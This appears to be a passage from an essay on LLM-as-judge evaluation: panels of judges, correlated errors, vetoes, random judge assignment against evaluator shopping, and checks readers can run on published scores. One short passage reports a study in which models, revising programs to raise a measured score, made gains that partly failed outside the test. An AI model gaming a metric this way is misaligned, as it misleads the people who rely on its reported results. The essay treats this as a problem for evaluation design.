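A panel combines several judges' verdicts on the same answer. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) made the original case for panels of AI judges in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. They compared a panel of three small models from different companies with GPT-4, then the usual judge. On three sets of factual questions, the panel's agreement with human graders, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.76 to 0.91, compared with 0.63 to 0.84 for GPT-4. The panel also cost less than a seventh as much.

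The result is weaker evidence for panels than it seems. One of the three members, Claude 3 Haiku, did slightly better than the panel on one set and nearly as well on the other two. GPT-4 was also poorly prompted. Its kappa on one set rose from 0.63 to 0.73 when Verga and colleagues told it not to overthink. Still, nobody knew beforehand that Haiku would do so well, and a panel is a reasonable choice for an organizer who can't tell which judge is best.

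How much a panel can improve on its members depends on whether they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on questions about what follows from, or best explains, a short text. Each question had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. The number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the panel is

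effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r the average correlation between their errors. On the main dataset, r was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/r, or about 2.6, and the first five judges already provided almost 2.

| Dataset | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge's accuracy | Effective votes |
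|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 2.2 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.4 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.5 |

Comparing the panel with the best single judge is a little unfair to the panel, because an organizer would need human labels to know which judge was best. But even when all nine judges agreed on an MNLI question, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never be wrong when they all agreed. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or by a standard statistical estimate of each judge's reliability, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

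Some of the correlation comes from the questions, because people also disagreed on many of them and any judge that sided with the minority counts as wrong. Kohli estimates that ten people would have provided only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the same datasets, which is still about twice as many as the AI judges provided.

Judges from different companies are not necessarily independent. Kohli's most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found a correlation of 0.56 between the errors of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which makes the three judges worth only 1.4 independent votes. Each was 91% to 93% accurate, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

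Hossain and colleagues raised the effective number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8 by adding weaker, downloadable models to a panel of six leading ones. This didn't always make the verdicts more accurate. On one dataset, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On another, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

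Replacing one or two judges may be enough to improve a panel. Li, Yu and Li (2026) started with the five or seven most accurate of 32 judges in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* and replaced up to two that duplicated the others. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points and their measure of diversity rose by 25% to 56%, even though the replacements were individually less accurate. They chose and tested the panels on the same questions, so some of the small gain in accuracy may be luck. Asking one model several times helps least. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that five votes from a small Qwen model were right 48.2% of the time, compared with 46.3% for a single vote.

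Because judges share errors, counting each vote as separate evidence can also make a result look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues drew samples of 100 pairs of answers from one category and had ten judges vote on each pair. The difference between the two sides was significant in 79% of samples when they counted all 1,000 votes separately, but in 52% when they counted each pair once. An organizer should therefore calculate margins of error from the number of questions, not the number of votes.

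Another approach is to give more weight to judges who seem better at telling systems apart. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, extend the Bradley–Terry method by giving each judge a sensitivity g:

P(judge prefers system i to system j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g × (strength of i − strength of j)))

The strengths are on a logarithmic scale. If system i is stronger by 1, a judge with a sensitivity of 2 prefers it 88% of the time, and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.5 prefers it 62% of the time. Xu and colleagues show that treating such judges as equally sensitive biases the estimated strengths, and that more data then makes the ranking look more certain without making it more correct. Their method needs no human labels, but it can only measure how well a judge agrees with the ranking that the pool supports. If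 most of the pool shares a bias, the method will give less weight to any judge that doesn't share it.

### A veto for lenient judges

A majority vote works badly when most judges are too lenient. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models judged AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

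Jain and colleagues tried a minority veto, which rejects a piece of feedback if at least 4 of the 14 judges call it invalid. The veto caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote. When they used each rule to estimate the share of valid feedback from each of six systems, the largest error was 2.8 percentage points with the veto and 4.8 with the majority vote.

The veto is much more accurate on the overall share of valid feedback than on individual items, because its two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. Suppose 92.5% of a system's feedback is valid, about the average here. The veto wrongly rejects 4.5% of the valid items, which lowers the score by 4.2 points, and wrongly accepts 69.1% of the invalid ones, which raises it by 5.2, so the estimate is only one point too high. But if 70% of another system's feedback were valid and the judges made mistakes at the same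 rates, the estimate would be 88%. An organizer should therefore use human labels from systems of varied quality to choose how many votes a veto needs.

Fitting a system to a few judges is less useful under a veto, because bad feedback passes only if at least 11 of the 14 judges accept it. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) tested the strictest version, which accepts a database query only if every judge approves. However, vetoes also reject more good answers. If five independent judges each reject 4% of good answers, a unanimity rule rejects 18%. Vetoes also cannot catch errors that all judges share, and more than a quarter of the invalid feedback in Jain and colleagues' data got past all 14.

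### Correlation weakens shopping and panels

When judges agree closely, a shopper gains little by choosing among them, but a panel of them is also little better than one judge. The table applies the formulas for the best of several verdicts and for effective votes to a pool of nine judges.

| Correlation between judges | Shopper's expected gain (standard deviations) | Panel's effective votes |
|---|---|---|
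| 0 | 1.49 | 9.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.33 | 3.5 |
| 0.4 | 1.15 | 2.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.94 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 1.1 |

As judges become more correlated, panels lose their advantage much faster than shoppers do. At a correlation of 0.4, close to what Kohli found, a panel has effectively lost about three quarters of its votes, while a shopper has lost only 23% of the gain. The two correlations may differ in a real pool, because the shopper's gain depends on how correlated the judges' overall scores are, and the panel's advantage depends on how correlated their errors are on single questions. Still, moderate correlation doesn't justify letting developers choose their judge.

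### A procedure for assigning judges

To prevent evaluator shopping, an organizer has to block several other ways of getting a favorable judge besides choosing one directly. The steps below do this in order.

1. Someone with no stake in the result fixes the pool of judges.
2. Judges enter the pool only after passing an accuracy test against human labels.
3. Developers hand over their final answers.
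4. A public random seed decides which judge grades which answers.
5. Nobody gets a second draw.
6. The organizer publishes every verdict.

**Choosing the pool.** A developer who can't choose the judge can still try to fill the pool with favorable ones. In Zhu and colleagues' study, GPT trails Gemini by 0.03 points with all five judges and by 0.16 when the GPT judge is left out. Whoever chooses the pool therefore shouldn't be a developer or depend on developers for money. Dave and colleagues' simulated market includes an evaluator that depends on submission fees from the companies it grades, and those companies can inflate their scores by submitting several versions and keeping the best.

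Barring each judge from grading its own company's system distorts direct scores when some judges are more lenient than others. Gemini is the most lenient of the five judges, so Gemini's system would lose its highest score and fall from first place to third, behind GPT and Claude. A fairer rule is to compare any two systems using only judges related to neither, which puts Gemini 0.16 points ahead of GPT. However, the companies being compared also make many of the best judges, so the organizer may have to do without them.

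**Testing accuracy.** Without an accuracy test, a lottery can pick a judge that barely distinguishes good answers from bad, which helps weak systems. The test should measure performance on good and bad answers separately, because a judge that accepts everything can still score well overall. In Jain and colleagues' data, such a judge would have been right more than 90% of the time. The test should also use answers that weren't used to tune the judge's prompt. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the small set used for tuning, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set.

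Most of the work is human labeling, which took Jain and colleagues about 200 hours for the output of five models. A strict test may also leave a pool of very accurate judges that share most of their errors, as GPT, Claude and Grok did, making it easier to find a bias that sways them all.

Even with a good pool, random assignment gives up the advantage of using the judge best suited to each task. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, trained a program to predict which of ten judges would be reliable on each item, then combined the verdicts of the most promising ones. On judging whether answers were supported by retrieved documents, the combined verdicts had a correlation (tau) of 0.68 with human ratings, compared with 0.63 for the best single judge and 0.58 for the average of all ten. The best judge also changed with the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the strongest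 at checking whether summaries were supported by their source, but among the weakest at checking whether they were complete.

An organizer can keep some of this advantage by testing judges separately for each type of question and drawing only from those that pass for that type. Copying the prediction method as it stands would be riskier, because it uses features of the answer, such as length, which a developer could change to get a more favorable judge. Features of the question don't have this problem, because the developer can't change them.

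If developers can still change their systems after learning who the judges are, a random draw doesn't stop them from fitting their systems to those judges. They may do this without intending to cheat. In *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), three leading models repeatedly revised programs to improve a measured score. Nobody told them to exploit the test, but 30% of the improvements didn't carry over to settings outside it. Collecting the answers before the draw is safer than relying on access to a system that the developer can update. The drawback is that developers can't fix bugs until the next round.

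An organizer who draws judges in private could repeat the draw until a favored developer gets a favorable judge. To prevent this, the organizer first publishes the numbered list of judges, the exact rule for turning a random number into assignments, and a hash of the answers (a short code that changes if anyone alters them). The organizer also names a future source for the random number, such as next week's state lottery. For rotation, the number determines how to shuffle the questions, and the judges then take turns. Anyone can later check the assignments by repeating the calculation. The number must not depend on the answers, or a developer could try small changes in wording until the draw came out well. This procedure delays the evaluation by a few days.

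The organizer should not let developers draw a second time. Suppose one judge in five favors a developer and the organizer draws one judge for the whole evaluation. The developer has a 20% chance of getting that judge in one draw, but a 49% chance of getting it at least once in three. A developer can also get another draw by withdrawing after a bad one and entering again, so the organizer should list withdrawals and keep earlier results public when a developer enters a new version. Second draws matter much less when the organizer draws a judge separately for each question. Picking the best of five such draws would gain Qwen only about 0.13 points.

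This rule is hard to apply because judges sometimes fail for technical reasons, such as an outage or an unreadable reply. In Jain and colleagues' data, 9.7% of verdicts were missing at first, and the majority vote's largest error was 14.8 points. After they recovered most of the missing verdicts, the largest error was 4.8 points. The organizer should decide before the draw what counts as a failure and which judge will be the replacement, because choosing afterwards could change the result as much as a new draw.

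The organizer should publish every judge's verdict, because an organizer who publishes only the final ranking could drop an inconvenient judge and call it an outlier. *LLM-FACETS* (2026), a tool for running several judges at once, reports each judge's score and reasoning and how far the judges disagree. It also flags outlying judges, which helps in finding faults, but the organizer should remove a judge only under a rule published before the draw.

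Full publication also gives developers free data on what each judge rewards, which they can use to tune their next systems to those judges. The organizer can limit this by using new questions and replacing some of the judges in each round, but then has to run another accuracy test, and scores from different rounds are harder to compare.

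## Checking a reported result

Readers of a published score can work out how much the choice of judge could have affected it, even if they had no say in that choice. Some checks require only the publication and perhaps a question to the developer. The most informative check is to have other judges grade the system's answers, which requires access to them.

### Whether the developer specified the judge and fixed it in advance

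A full specification of a judge includes its exact version, the company that serves it, the prompt, the rating scale, the settings and the number of runs. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of how sensitive judges are to their prompts, for example, gives the exact version and provider of each of its 25 judges, and its logs record for every call whether the provider switched off reasoning as requested.

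The judge's reasoning setting can matter. In Han and Kim's study, GPT-6 Luna agreed least with voters, but it ran with reasoning off, while the two larger Anthropic judges reasoned a little. So Han and Kim can't tell whether the model or the setting caused the poor agreement.

Undisclosed settings don't always affect the results. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), three of the four judges ran through a service that didn't disclose its temperature (the setting that controls randomness). When the researchers replaced replies from an earlier run with new replies to the same prompts, at most 12 of any judge's 1,152 scores changed, and the conclusions stayed the same.

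Li and colleagues, who built the program for predicting which judges would be reliable, had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the completeness of summaries with two slightly different prompts. About 30% of the scores changed by a point, but for 439 of 495 summaries, switching prompts made no difference to whether the judge matched the human score. A developer could therefore pick the prompt that gives higher scores and still report much the same accuracy.

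The specification should also include the rule for unreadable replies. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang had pairs of judges debate which of two answers was better, and accuracy rose by up to 32 points between the first round and the last. But their software counted an unreadable first reply as a vote for answer A, and they hadn't recorded how often this happened. They concluded that they couldn't attribute the improvement to the debates.

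The best evidence that a developer chose the judge before seeing the scores is a dated record. Han and Kim released theirs, including the changes they made to their plan. For example, after seeing three judges' results, they changed the rule for combining all five judges' votes so that ties and missing verdicts no longer counted. Readers can see from the record that none of the four hypotheses depended on that rule. Without such a record, the next best evidence is that the developer used the benchmark's default judge, provided it became the default before the system came out. A developer who used another judge should explain why.

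Readers should also find out whether the judge and the winning system come from the same company, whether the system was trained on the judge's outputs, and whether the developer used the judge as a reward model. Any of these could inflate the system's score.

### Whether the judge has changed since the last result

Suppose a company's old system scored 62 and its new one scores 70, but the company also replaced the judge. Having the new judge grade the old system's answers would separate the two effects. If it gives them 67, the change of judge accounts for 5 of the 8 points and the change of system for 3.

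Yang, Hou and Yang tested whether newer or larger judges are reliably better. They compared four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and four successive releases from the developer MiniMax. Only two of 18 tests between one version and the next showed a significant change in accuracy, and both compared the smallest Qwen model with the next size up. No MiniMax release differed from its predecessor by more than 2.2 points.

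Two versions of a judge can have similar accuracy and still reach different verdicts. If each is right on 85% of pairs and they never err on the same pair, they disagree on 30%. To measure how verdicts change between versions, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three judges score the same research proposals, then compared the top 30% of proposals under each version.

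| Replacement | Change in average score (standard deviations) | Share of the top 30% that changed | Excess over a rerun of the same version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (may be chance) | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

Gemma's average score hardly changed, but the new version scored weak proposals lower and strong ones higher, so no fixed correction to the old scores could reproduce the new ones. The change may well be an improvement, because the new version was much better at distinguishing sound proposals from flawed ones.

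The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, so a reader would have missed the problem by looking only at sample comments but seen it in the distribution of scores. The same version worked normally on code reviews, so a judge that works on one task may not work on another.

A reader also can't assume that newer judges are stricter. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, but DeepSeek's "pro" model was more lenient than its "flash" model.

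Zhang and Yang propose a trial of about 200 calls before replacing a judge. If more than half of the scores are identical, the evaluator shouldn't use the new judge. If the order of the items changes more than it does in a rerun, the evaluator should regrade everything. If only the average moves, a correction is enough. Zhang and Yang settled on the exact thresholds after seeing much of their data, so the thresholds are a starting point.

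### Re-judging the answers

If the developer has published the system's answers, anyone can have other judges grade them. Otherwise, outsiders have only one judge's score and can't tell how much it differs from the scores other judges would give.

Someone who re-judges a result can shop too, by publishing only the judge that overturns it. To prevent this:

1. Choose the pool before seeing any verdicts. Include the original judge and the other judges that the developer could reasonably have used, from several companies.
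2. Keep the answers, the prompt and the scoring rules the same.
3. Run the original judge again. If it doesn't reproduce the published result, the cause may be noise or an update to the model, and comparisons with other judges will be hard to interpret.
4. Publish every judge's result with its margin of error.

When a report claims that one system beats another, the lead is the figure to compare across judges, because a judge's general leniency cancels out. The table shows three possible patterns of leads. System A's developer used judge 1 and published a 9-point lead over system B. Judges 1 and 2 come from A's developer, and the others come from companies unrelated to either system. The example assumes that all the leads are well outside their margins of error.

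| Pattern | Judge 1 (published) | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 | Judge 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sign throughout | +9 | +6 | +5 | +7 | +4 |
| Sign depends on one judge | +9 | −5 | −4 | −6 | −5 |
| Sign depends on judge family | +9 | +8 | −4 | −6 | −5 |

The winner is the same under every judge, so the choice of judge affected only the size of the lead. The lead averages 6.2 points, so "4 to 9 points" is a fairer description than "9 points".

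If A wins only under the published judge, the developer may have shopped for that judge or may have honestly picked an unusual one. The judge could also be right. A's win is unproven until it is checked against a sample of human labels.

If judges from model A's family disagree with unrelated judges about whether A is better, the reader should rely on the unrelated judges and, if possible, on people, because the family's judges can't resolve the disagreement. Recognizing this pattern takes at least two judges from A's family, since one may not be typical.

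Han and Kim's data show how misleading a single judge from a model family can be. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between each judge's scores for a company's systems and the voters' scores.

| Judge | Anthropic's systems | Google's | OpenAI's | Mistral's | Alibaba's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −15.9 | −19.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −15.4 | −16.9 |
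| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −6.6 | −3.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 | −12.5 | −14.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 | −10.5 | −6.2 |

Two of Anthropic's three judges favored Anthropic's systems, and the third disfavored them. An OpenAI judge favored them most. Haiku and Flash-Lite had very similar preferences even though they come from different companies, so counting them as two independent judges would be a mistake.

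Not all of these differences are favoritism. Voters ranked the Google and OpenAI systems in the top four places and Anthropic's in the bottom three. A judge that shared the voters' tastes but applied them more consistently would exaggerate those gaps and so seem to favor Google and OpenAI over Anthropic, as Haiku and Flash-Lite do. Greater consistency can't explain why Luna favored Anthropic.

All five judges scored the Mistral and Alibaba systems lower than voters did. The judges could therefore all agree on the winner of a comparison involving one of these systems and still contradict the voters.

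### What agreement between judges shows

Someone without human labels will often check a result by repeating the evaluation with a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this check. They expected rankings to stay similar when the judge changed, with a median tau above 0.8 between the judges' rankings and the human one, but the median was only 0.67.

Han and Kim then looked at pairs of systems, using the cheapest judge from each of the three companies. Voters had a statistically clear favorite in 23 pairs. For each judge, Han and Kim counted how many of these pairs had a clear winner and how often that winner was the voters' favorite. They did the same for each combination of two judges, counting only the pairs where both judges' results had the same clear winner.

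| Judges | Pairs with a clear winner | Winner matches voters |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna | 8 | 7 |

On average, a single judge's conclusions matched the voters' 80% of the time, while conclusions shared by two judges matched 90% of the time. The whole gain came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Haiku and Flash-Lite got the same pair wrong, so checking one against the other didn't help.

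The check's usefulness depends on which judge one starts with. Adding either of the other judges to Luna would have removed six of Luna's seven wrong conclusions and kept all seven right ones. But adding Luna to Haiku would have removed 15 right conclusions, kept the only wrong one, and left a conclusion for just 35% of the pairs.

A reader with two judges can't tell which of these situations applies. Frequent disagreement suggests that one of the judges is unreliable, but doesn't show which one. A third judge would have made Luna stand out here, but only the human votes showed that Luna was the poor match.

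Collecting more verdicts wouldn't have solved the problem. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, Luna failed to settle on the voters' favorite in 16 of the 23 pairs. Haiku and Flash-Lite settled on the favorite in 22 pairs with only 25 verdicts. The study is small, though, and the benefit of a second judge depends entirely on Luna, which might have done better with reasoning turned on.

Human votes are an imperfect reference too. In battles where all three cheap judges picked a winner, all three contradicted the voter 15.8% of the time, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements with voters had been independent. Much of this disagreement was probably noise in the votes rather than a bias the judges share. Each battle has only one vote, and when a voter prefers the worse response, every good judge disagrees with that voter. Across the 23 pairs, where individual voters' quirks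 average out, the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion.

Han and Kim also cite Arena's finding that even when 12 judges unanimously chose the same response, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. In the other 39% of these battles, either the judges or the voter was wrong, and we can't tell from the votes alone how often it was the judges.

It helps to know how well people agree with one another. On one dataset used by Yang, Hou and Yang, the best judge agreed with the human labels more (a kappa of 0.62) than people agreed with one another (0.56). Labels that noisy can't show whether one good judge is better than another. Several labels per answer would help, and for technical questions they should come from experts.

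### How many verdicts a conclusion rests on

Yorke's reruns of one judge showed that an overall score can stay almost the same while many of the verdicts behind it change. In *Thumb on the scale*, Daniel Epstein found the same after replacing the judge. Epstein used 378 player actions from nine games of a scripted exercise about an AI security incident. In these games, a player states an action's odds of success, and an adjudicator turns them into a number that a 20-sided die must reach. Epstein kept the actions and dice rolls but replaced the adjudicator, so any change in outcomes came from the adjudicator.

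Under the rulebook, 271 actions succeeded. Under a panel of four AI judges from different companies, 279 did. The panel changed 40 outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, but the totals differ by only 8 because most of these changes cancelled out.

Some of these changes are noise. Epstein didn't rerun the panel, but single judges with the same freedom as its members changed 14% to 16% of their own outcomes on a second run. The rulebook adds no noise, so replacing it with one such judge should change about half as many outcomes, 7% to 8%, by chance alone. Replacing it with the panel changed 10.6%. Judges that could only adjust the rulebook's number changed 3% to 6% of theirs on a second run.

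The changes affected some of the exercise's published findings more than others. The finding that the players would adopt a condition on releasing future AI agents rested on 190 rulings and held in all nine games under both the rulebook and the panel. The finding that a new generation of agents would resume its predecessors' work rested on only 15 rulings, and held in six games under the rulebook and nine under the panel. Rerunning a single judge also changed the number of games in which this second finding held.

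A benchmark's overall score may be based on 500 answers, but a claim that the system is best at medical questions may be based on only 20 of them. Readers should also check how much of the score the judge awards. If a program checks 85% of the points and a judge awards the other 15%, changing the judge can move the score by at most 15 points out of 100.

Epstein's exercise has no correct answers, so it can't show whether the panel ruled better than the rulebook. The exercise also comes from the Long Game Project, with which Epstein is affiliated.

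### What reporting standards would reveal

Several standards tell evaluators what to disclose. One of them, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, covers tests of chemical and biological risk. Developers usually want a low score on these tests, so a shopper would look for a strict judge. For full credit, a developer must name the judge model, describe any modifications to it, give an example prompt, and state whether the judge graded each answer more than once and, if so, how the grades were combined. The developer must also say whether anyone validated the judge, and either report how closely it agreed with human graders or another judge or explain why nobody tested this.

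*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for audits of AI systems. It covers how the developer selected and paid the auditors, and the accompanying notes mention "opinion shopping". But the checklist is about people and organizations rather than judge models, and it has no question about whether the developer approached other auditors first. Developers rarely disclose even how they selected and paid the auditors they used. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 published evaluations from 0 to 2 on each kind of information, and the category covering selection, pay and conflicts of interest had the lowest average, 0.15.

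*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) provides the standard most likely to expose evaluator shopping, a list of 45 questions. Under this standard, evaluators should state which models, prompts and settings they tried before choosing the judge, what results these gave, and why they stopped looking.

| Information about the judge | *STREAM (ChemBio)* | Staufer and colleagues | Chehbouni and colleagues |
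|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version and date of use | No (model name only) | No | Yes |
| Prompt | Example, for full credit | No | Yes |
| Agreement with people | Yes, or a reason for not testing it | No | Yes |
| Other judges tried, with results | No | No | Yes, results "if possible" |
| Whether the evaluator chose the judge before seeing the system's scores | No | No | No |

A developer could try ten judges, publish the most favorable result and still get full marks for its grader under STREAM. STREAM does require developers to state whether they decided before or after the test what score would count as dangerous. Extending that rule to the choice of judge would solve much of this problem.

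An outsider usually can't see a developer's trial runs, so questions about them are useful only if the developer answers honestly. But companies that serve judge models may have records of these runs. Han and Kim downloaded all 60,000 of their judges' replies again from the providers and matched them to the original requests. An auditor could ask a developer to do the same, though this wouldn't reveal trials run with a downloadable judge on the developer's own computers.

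### A checklist for readers

1. Find the judge's exact version, prompt, scale, settings and number of runs.
2. Look for a dated record showing that the developer chose the judge before seeing the scores.
3. Ask which other judges and prompts the developer tried, and what scores they gave.
4. Check whether the judge is related to the winner or helped to train it.
5. Before comparing a score with an older one, make sure that the same version of the judge graded both.
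6. Check how ties, refusals and unreadable replies affected the score.
7. Compare the lead with its margin of error and with the change when the same judge runs again.
8. Count the verdicts behind the specific claim, not just those behind the overall score.
9. Re-judge the answers with a pool chosen in advance, and report every judge's result.
10. Compare a sample of the verdicts with labels from several people per answer.
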